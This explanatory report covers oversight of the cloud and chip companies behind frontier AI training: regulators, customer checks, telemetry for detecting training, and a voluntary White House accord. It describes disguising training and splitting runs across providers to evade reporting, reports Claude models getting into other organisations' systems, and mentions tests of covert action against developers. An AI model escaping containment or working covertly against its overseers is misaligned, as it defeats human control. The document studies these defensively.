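# Who should oversee the cloud and chip companies behind frontier AI training

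## Compute providers, their reports and the two kinds of regulator

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Compute providers are the fairly small group of companies that design those chips, or fill data centres with them and either rent out the capacity or use it for their own models. They can see better than any outsider how much computation goes where, and outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose, or are required, to report. Governments have only begun to decide who should check those reports.

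On 4 October 2026 US President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, on what responsibility the federal government should have over the technology. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who from 2017 to 2020 chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what companies tell investors. Another president might have picked a central banker. Whether that would change anything for compute providers depends on what securities regulators and central bankers do, and on how much of a regulator's past carries over into a new job.

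### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four leaders has run a central bank or a banking supervisor. Of the members listed in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent comes closest, because his post makes him chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the committee of US financial regulators that watches for systemic risk.

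*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. The 120 days therefore end on about 12 February 2027. Wiles may extend the work or move the task force's functions to another government agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, an account of a copy of the charter that Politico obtained. A transfer would matter much more than an extension, because the choice of agency would largely determine who oversees whom.

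The charter directs the group to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition" (capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees). It also calls for ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", which weighs against creating a new regulator. But the group must also examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. As described, that duty would not cover a cloud company that only rents out chips unless the drafters widened it.

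At the first meeting the members divided the work. Michael took incident reporting, Kupor critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of implementing the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed at the White House in September. The group also commissioned a risk study from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

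Clayton's statements mostly lean the same way. He told CNBC on 30 September that consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department can already deal with harms from AI, and he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He offered his old agency as a model: "We promoted, in my time at the SEC, both capital formation and investor protection," according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After the task force's first meeting, he added that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

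On 17 October, Clayton called the government "the cop on the beat" and gave a reason for considering mandatory incident reports. During tests between May and August, AI agents from the developer Anthropic had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Mandatory reporting is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. Product-liability law lets an injured party sue after the harm, but it does not generally oblige a company to tell the government what its systems did in testing. A general duty to do so would probably need a new statute or rule. Clayton seems to have left room for one, since he has also said that the group will weigh what Congress could do.

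His remark about finance is the most relevant to the choice of regulator. In a Wall Street Journal interview, as paraphrased by El Cronista, he pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. In Hindustan Times's looser version, he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and cites the risk-management models that the two agencies use. In both versions, he treats the central bank and the securities regulator as examples of the same method, negotiation with the companies.

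That method has a mixed record. International capital rules have long let large banks calculate some of their own risks with internal models, provided a supervisor approves the models. In 2004 the SEC started a similar voluntary programme for the five biggest US investment banks. It closed the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns had needed a rescue and Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt. The programme's failure shows that a regulator can take part in the modelling and still miss the risk, although one case does not show that joint work on risk models must fail.

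In July the administration was weighing a related idea, an independent body to vet the safety of AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws a less hopeful lesson from finance: self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight. To the extent that FINRA works, it does so under a public agency that can overrule it, and an AI body would need a similar overseer.

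### Who the compute providers are and what they report

Compute providers come in four types.

- **Chip designers** create the processors on which training runs. Nvidia is the largest. It designs the chips, other firms manufacture them, and after a sale Nvidia has no routine view of what a buyer computes.
- **Large clouds** rent out computing of every sort, AI training included. Amazon Web Services, on which Anthropic has trained models, is one.
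- **Specialised AI clouds** rent out little except AI chips. CoreWeave, a US company with shares on the Nasdaq exchange, is the best known, and it has borrowed heavily to buy its equipment.
- **Developers with their own data centres** supply themselves. Meta trains models in data centres that it runs for its own use, though it rents capacity as well.

Several companies belong to more than one type. Google designs chips, rents them out through its cloud and trains its Gemini models on them, so a regulator for "clouds" and a regulator for "AI developers" would both oversee it. Membership of the White House accord doesn't follow the types either. At least four of its six corporate signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) are compute providers, but Amazon and Microsoft, which own the two largest clouds, are not in El Cronista's list.

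All these companies already send reports to somebody. The main ones look like this:

| Report | Who makes it | Who receives it | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts, business risks, notices of certain major events | Providers with shares listed in the US | The SEC and the public | Duty |
| Applications for licences to export advanced chips | Chip designers and other exporters | The US Commerce Department | Duty, where export rules call for a licence |
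| Energy and water use | Operators of all but small data centres in the EU | A European database, through national authorities | Duty |
| Notice that a model's training has passed 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting computation), or will pass it | The model's developer, whoever owns the chips | The European Commission | Duty |
| Outside auditors' reports on security controls | Clouds | Customers, usually in confidence | Choice, though large customers tend to insist |
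| Early warnings of AI incidents | AI developers | The US federal government | Mostly choice; Clayton's group is considering a duty |

The oldest reporting duties concern money and exports. No US agency receives a regular report of how much computation a given customer has used, and for what, although cloud companies meter usage to bill their customers. The US came closer to requiring such a report in October 2023, when President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from owners of very large computing clusters, including the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European notice does cover computation, but it comes from the developer. A cloud company that hosts the training run need not send one, even where it has better figures.

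### The two kinds of regulator

A systemic-risk regulator tries to stop one firm's failure from spreading through a whole system. The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, all do this. They mostly protect third parties: depositors, borrowers, and businesses that would lose credit in a panic. Shareholders come last, and the authorities may let them lose everything if a bank fails. Prudential supervisors, who monitor the soundness of individual firms, set minimum levels of capital and ready cash, run stress tests, and send examiners to inspect records, systems and staff. They usually keep the findings confidential. If examiners find a problem, the supervisor can order the bank to fix it before anyone suffers a loss.

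The OCC (2026) has written a framework for its examiners that covers banks' use of AI under sixteen headings, including third-party and vendor risk, operational resilience, testing and "independent challenge", and sorts AI uses into tiers by risk. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), US bank regulators have asked banks this autumn what limits they place on their AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, whether humans remain involved in the important ones, and how they would shut an autonomous system down. Regulators could ask a cloud company nearly all of these questions, but for now the examiners in these inquiries are questioning banks, and they look at compute providers mainly as banks' suppliers.

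An investor-protection regulator tries to stop people from buying and selling securities on false or incomplete information. The SEC, the standard example, protects current and prospective investors chiefly by making companies publish registration documents, annual reports and accounts checked by an outside auditor. A company's duty to be accurate, and in many cases to disclose, covers only material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. The SEC punishes false statements, mostly after they are made. It brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Jay Clayton was chairman, which led to over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, according to the official biography cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The SEC sends examiners into brokers and fund managers. It treats most compute providers as ordinary listed companies, whose filings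 it reviews instead.

The difference in power is easy to miss. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to run its business more safely. The SEC can generally tell a listed company only to describe truthfully how it runs its business, and a company that discloses a dangerous practice in full has, as far as securities law goes, largely done its duty. (The threat of embarrassment does some work here. How much depends on whether investors mind.)

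Suppose intruders break into a large cloud provider and copy the weights of a customer's frontier model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A securities regulator would ask whether the theft is material to the provider's shareholders, and for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, it might well not be. A prudential supervisor with authority over the provider would ask which other customers rely on the same access controls, and whether they include a bank or a payment system. Neither regulator's current job includes asking what the thieves could do with the model.

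The two kinds of regulator overlap somewhat. For example, the chairman of the SEC sits on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and the SEC's rules for money-market funds are partly meant to prevent runs. The distinction is based on an agency's main purpose, which tends to determine what it prioritizes when time is short.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" has two meanings. European Union law uses it to describe frontier AI, but that alone does not mean frontier AI belongs with the systemic-risk regulators.

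In finance, systemic risk means contagion. A specialised cloud company that has borrowed against its chips might lose its biggest customer and miss payments. Its lenders would take losses, mark down their other loans to data-centre companies and stop renewing them, leaving a second cloud company that had done nothing wrong unable to refinance. Whether this becomes systemic depends on how large the loans are and who holds them. Central bankers have begun to worry about this kind of chain. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87 per cent of contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their reasons included complex AI-related financing and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would pull down the stock market. Such a survey measures concern, which follows the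 news. Still, these worries are about compute providers as borrowers and as stocks, and a central bank knows how to investigate them.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). The risk must be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because a model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The risk doesn't depend on any firm failing, so a model that helps someone make a pathogen poses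 a systemic risk in the Act's sense even if the developer, its cloud provider and the banks that lent to them are financially sound.

Financial risk and risk from AI models can each occur without the other, and only some regulatory tools work for both. A capital buffer helps a cloud provider survive a bad year but does nothing about a stolen or dangerous model. Examination is more widely useful, because both risks require tracing who depends on whom and asking how to switch something off. The risks can also overlap. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November of rogue AI agents exploiting weaknesses in the financial system, in which case a model failure would lead to a financial one.

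### Mandate, staff and leader

A regulator's "background" in investor protection or systemic risk can mean its mandate (what the law requires and allows it to do), the expertise of its staff, or the career of its leader. Economists have gathered evidence on staff expertise from banks and listed companies. The three usually match in an established agency. They may not in a new one, and in the Super Intelligence Force they do not.

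Clayton has degrees in engineering and law, and he spent more than two decades at the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. His experience extends beyond investor protection. During the 2008 crisis he worked on the sale of Bear Stearns to JPMorgan Chase, Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers' assets and Berkshire Hathaway's investment in Goldman Sachs, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton, a Trump loyalist*. He saw financial contagion up close as a lawyer for the companies involved, but he wasn't the official responsible for stopping it.

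The 2,300 enforcement actions were the work of the SEC, a large agency with subpoena powers and a staff of lawyers and accountants. Neither the powers nor the staff came with him to the task force. Its charter refers to threats and overregulation and leaves enforcement to others. The deputies who will draft most of its proposals run a defence research office, a consumer-protection agency and a personnel office.

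The approach Clayton has described so far does not look much like the SEC's either. In October he called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and companies, so that officials know about each step as the companies take it. A securities regulator makes companies disclose information to the public, where candour is risky and lawyers check every line. Bank supervisors talk with firms privately, continuously and frankly about their weaknesses, and can insist on this because they have the legal power to examine banks and order changes. As things stand, the Super Intelligence Force would be asking for the same candour without those powers.

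## What a compute provider can measure and report

To bill its customers and keep its machines running, a cloud company already records much of what an overseer of AI training would want to know: who the customer is, which chips it has, how long it has had them and how heavily they are used. The cloud company usually doesn't know what the customer is making with them.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed putting these records to public use. Governments already oblige banks to watch their own customers for money laundering, and the proposal would give compute providers a similar position between AI developers and the state. It has four roles:

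- **Securer.** The provider protects the models and data in its buildings from theft. A careful provider with careful customers can probably hold off opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state.
- **Record keeper.** The provider keeps high-level information about its customers and their use of computing, so that officials can follow trends and trace who did what after an accident. This is highly feasible, because providers collect most of the information anyway.
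- **Verifier.** The provider checks who its customers are and whether their use of the chips matches what they have declared. Identity, the type of work and the amount of computation all look feasible to check for very large jobs. The code and the data do not.
- **Enforcer.** The provider cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. Closing an account is easy. Blocking one particular model is not, because the provider can't see which model is running.

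Most of the later technical work concerns the verifier's role, in which an overseer depends most on what the provider reports. A regulator can find out fairly easily whether a cloud company closed an account, but would struggle to find out whether 20,000 chips were used to train a model throughout March. Heim and colleagues accept that providers with these duties would need oversight themselves, including spot checks and perhaps licences.

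### Who the customer is

The identity check has a more detailed design, which Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed from banking. The US government would set a threshold of computation at about the level of the largest models of the day. A provider would have to check any customer heading past it, roughly like this:

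1. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, and lists of its directors and senior managers.
2. It identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it.
3. It compares all this with government registries and with lists of parties under sanctions or export restrictions.
4. It asks what the computing is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.
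5. It keeps watching for changes, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only run finished models.
6. It reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and keeps a record of whom it served and whom it refused.

A high-risk customer might have unclear funding, or might ask for far more computing than today's leading models need. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any customer that reached it before being checked. Egan and Heim expect providers to usually know about orders this large in advance, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and usually have to be negotiated with a sales team. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it.

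The check is harder when a customer hides behind a shell company. Egan and Heim thought a US rule due to start in January 2024 might help, because it would make companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so there is less ownership information to check American shell companies against.

US banks had a legal duty to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but for more than a decade regulators didn't enforce it and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Most cloud providers would probably ignore a know-your-customer duty too, unless someone checked that they complied.

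### Chips, hours, network traffic and power

A customer that orders tens of thousands of AI chips on one very fast network probably intends to train a large model, and it can't hide the order from the provider, which supplies the hardware. From the number of chips and hours, the provider can also calculate the most computation the customer could have done. But the same cluster could train one large model, train ten small ones, or answer users' questions with a finished model (inference).

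Workload classification distinguishes training from inference by how the machines behave. In large-scale training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. Inference tends to rise and fall with demand. Training chips also work in step, so their power use peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which training left only about 3 per cent of a data centre's power budget free for extra servers, against about 21 per cent for inference. Six commercial providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues indicated that they often collect such data already, to tune their services.

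*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects high numerical precision as a reliable sign that a workload is training rather than inference, because developers have trained large models with low-precision, 8-bit numbers.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify AI training from nine simple readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second from Nvidia chips. None of these readings exposes a customer's code or data. In the baseline test, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by slowing the chips or mixing in inference, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had never seen it. Average accuracy fell to 92.2 per cent, and on the hardest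 disguises it ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

Even the baseline error rate could be a nuisance when few jobs are training. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a month and 20 of them are training. The classifier would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 980, so most of its alarms would be false. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer the sensitive setting and a provider to prefer the stricter one, which bothers fewer customers. An overseer that leaves the choice to the provider therefore lets the provider partly decide what to look for.

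The readings also come from software that the machines' operator may control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, in each case after learning from the other disguises.

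The fourth disguise alternated stretches of inference with small updates to a few of the model's parameters. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power that an update causes. They designed that rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might evade detection more often.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers whole data centres, but with simulated power traces. Gargiulo and Kulp's honest training runs were also all fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then learns from the good ones, mixes long stretches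 of inference with short updates, so an honest run of this kind might look much like the disguise they found hardest to detect.

### How much computation

Estimating the amount of computation is called compute accounting. The basic formula is:

**Total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip actually achieves. It is well below 100 per cent in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

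100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The total is about 2.6 × 10²⁶ at 30 per cent utilisation and about 4.3 × 10²⁶ at 50 per cent. The provider knows some of the inputs much better than others.

| Input | What the provider knows | What the customer knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many it allocated, and which model | How many worked on this training run rather than on other jobs |
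| Peak speed | The chip's rated speed for each number format | Which format the run used; 8-bit arithmetic is often about twice as fast as 16-bit |
| Utilisation | An estimate from power draw, network traffic or counters on the chip | The actual figure, from its training logs |
| Seconds | When the customer had the chips | When the run started, paused and finished |

Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. All three totals are more than 25 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which this cluster would pass in about three days. They are much closer to 10²⁶, the threshold at which President Biden's revoked order required developers to report. If the provider assumed 30 per cent utilisation while the customer achieved 50, the run would pass 10²⁶ on about day 23, but the provider's 80 per cent warning would not go off until about day 31.

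The formula also counts everything else the customer did with the chips. Developers experiment before and during a big run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the computation of the training itself. A customer that used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with about 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which could be below or above that threshold. The provider's total is an upper limit on the training computation, and only the customer's records can show how much lower the actual figure was.

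An overseer needs staff who can redo these calculations. Heim and colleagues give the example of a training run of 10²⁶ operations that uses about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. Multiplying those figures by a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cluster would reach 10²⁶ in under 60 days.

### What confidentiality hides

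Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data, and increasingly design their systems so that they can't. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines, where the customer controls all the software and the provider has trouble reading even the chips' counters. The provider still controls the network and can measure how much power the machines use.

A provider may be able to say that a customer probably trained a large model in the spring, using at most a certain amount of computation. It can't say whether the training data included virus genomes, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised. "Confidential computing" might eventually help by using a protected area of the chip to confirm one fact about a job, such as a test result, without exposing the rest. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these methods unproven in commercial use.

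An overseer therefore needs technical staff who can interpret power and network records and judge how far to trust a classifier. It also needs legal authority over both the developer and the provider, because a cloud company cannot produce records it never had.

### Runs spread over several providers

A developer could rent 100,000 chips from each of four providers in turn, for 25 days at a time, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so none of them would have to report if the reporting threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP.

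Bank customers did much the same when they split large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think splitting would be harder with computing. Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times the computation of the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. Few companies could supply even a tenth of such a run. But the difficulty depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. The run in the example above is only 3.5 times over and needs four providers. Under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, it would need 35. A low threshold therefore makes splitting harder, but it also covers more customers.

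Providers can look at how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it uses in total. A customer using 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and if it left after 25 days, the provider might reasonably ask why. Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that training runs split between providers are detectable, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that this relies on each provider recognising training on its own machines. A customer that can disguise its training can therefore also split it between providers without being detected.

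Providers could share information about their customers, but because they are competitors, US antitrust law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on the law, along with a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing their other customers. The technique works only if a customer uses the same identity with each provider.

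An overseer with the power to collect and combine providers' reports would avoid much of the difficulty of detecting a training run split across providers. It would need providers to identify beneficial owners in the same way and count computation in the same units. It would also need reports on customers whose computing use is well below the legal threshold, because the parts of a split run are small by design.

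### Developers that own their data centres

When Google or Meta trains a model in its own data centre, there is no customer to identify and no invoice to compare with the developer's report. The company has better information than an outside cloud provider would, since it can see the code, the data and the training logs. But it is reporting on itself and may have reasons to understate what it did.

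The technical tools are also weaker here because an owner controls the whole system, whereas a tenant usually can't alter the provider's measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an owner could replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs, and no improvement to the classifier would catch that. Rahman and Tajdari likewise assume that some protection in the hardware stops the owner from faking the readings. Chips could in principle sign their own measurements, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes. An auditor could instead use an outside probe, but would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

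Compute accounting can still work if the overseer starts from the whole data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how to estimate the total computation, for instance by counting the hours that chips were active, and then check how much of it the declared jobs account for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests verifiable receipts for each job. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity, none was left for a secret training run.

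The accounting has to be precise, though. In the 100,000-chip example, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is just under 3 per cent of the total, or the work of about 2,900 chips. A developer could account for 95 per cent of its computing and still have enough left for an undeclared run above the threshold. To rule that out, an overseer would need a chip count it could trust, access to the raw logs, and the right to enter the building and install its own meters.

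## Self-evaluation, outside audit and board review

No US agency has a general right to enter an AI data centre and install its own meters. The closest thing the country has to a system for checking frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. The accord, which is under 400 words long, calls for each company to check its own models, set up a team to review those checks, hire an outsider to review them again, and have everyone involved report to the company's own board. Factories and banks have worked under similar arrangements for years, and economists who tested some of them found that much depends on who picks the outsider.

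### How the accord is supposed to work

Suppose that a model under test breaks out of its test environment and starts probing another company's server. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first layer, internal controls, should notice the strange connection and stop the run. In practice, these controls are mostly software that scans records of the model's commands and network connections, plus engineers who respond to alarms. The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and the accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking.

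The second layer is an internal team that tests whether the first layer works. It would receive the alarms and the records. If the software took three hours to notice the intrusion, the team would have to find out why and make sure someone fixes the problem.

The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor may see, but OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and promised them access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, its engineers and saved copies of models from partway through training, depending on the job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR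 will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

The fourth layer is a committee of independent directors, which does no testing itself. It receives reports from the people who run the controls, from the internal team and from the outside auditor, and it must make sure that the company deals with their findings. The accord does not require anyone to send the auditor's findings to a government agency or to publish them, so the owner of the probed server would learn of the intrusion only if the developer chose to disclose it or another law required it.

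The accord came without a timetable. On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed on some dates, CNA (2026) reports:

- **By 31 December 2026**, the companies form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting their controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, they have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

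The order is a bit odd because a company that hires its auditor in December may have no written standard for the auditor to test against until late January. The standard will be the company's own, and if the auditor helps write it, the auditor will later be judging its own work.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" asked Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Barbry thought companies can't simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation grow louder. The FTC can also act against a company that deceives its customers, so it could act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor.

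Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right about the text. One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then evaluates them. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is fairly close to that, because Goodfire will help debug models during training and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

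For compute providers, the accord's biggest omission is infrastructure, because all four layers concern models. Nobody has to establish who is renting the chips, measure how much computation a customer has used, or show that thieves couldn't copy a customer's model from the provider's machines. An auditor of Google under the accord would look at Gemini and could ignore everything that Google's cloud customers do. Nvidia trains some models of its own, and the accord would apply to any of these at the frontier, but not to its main business, chip design. Nvidia signed the accord but took on no duties as a supplier of computing power, although Business Standard's *US AI accord* presents its signature as bringing that supplier into the same framework as the developers.

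Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, did not sign either. Anthropic, which trains models on Amazon's machines, did sign. Its auditor can read Anthropic's logs but would need Amazon's help to compare them with the meters in the data centre, and Amazon has not promised any.

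These gaps are less surprising given who wrote the text. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did too. The accord's last lines leave open the possibility that its steps might one day become law.

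### The company picks the checker

An evaluator can tilt its report towards what the client would like to read without lying. It can accept a narrower scope, choose the milder of two words, or leave out a finding that it can't quite prove. Each choice is defensible, but a client that can hire someone else next year gives the evaluator a reason to make all of them in the client's favour, even if the client never asks it to.

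Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says AI evaluators have told her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio reports her account in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could shop around for a good rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

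Evaluators have tried to set their own rules through AEF-1, an independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address the hope of future access. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces shared funders and staff across the field. For instance, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and both organisations are among OpenAI's four evaluators.

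Both posts are polemical, and in a field this small some overlap is inevitable. The overlap doesn't show that any particular evaluation was wrong. The point about future access is harder to answer, because it would apply even to an evaluator who behaved impeccably and had no friends in the industry. The company decides who gets access, and an evaluator's conflict policy can't change that.

### Providers own parts of their customers

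Cloud and chip companies have a second reason to go easy on the developers they serve, which is that some have a financial stake in them. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, after the agency used its legal powers to demand information from the companies. The cloud companies received rights to equity or a share of revenue, and some also gained rights to be consulted or a degree of control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services, and the partnerships could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

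The ties have since grown. In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, one of its customers.

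If Microsoft took on the enforcer's role described in the previous section, reporting OpenAI for breaking the rules and closing its account, it would lose revenue from one of its largest customers and reduce the value of its own investment. By contrast, a bank that reports a money launderer usually loses only the customer.

An investor has reasons to care about safety, since a catastrophe could wipe out its stake, and it may know more than an ordinary supplier would. But for those same reasons it would rather press the developer quietly than report to the government, so an overseer that relies on reports would still get too few.

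### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

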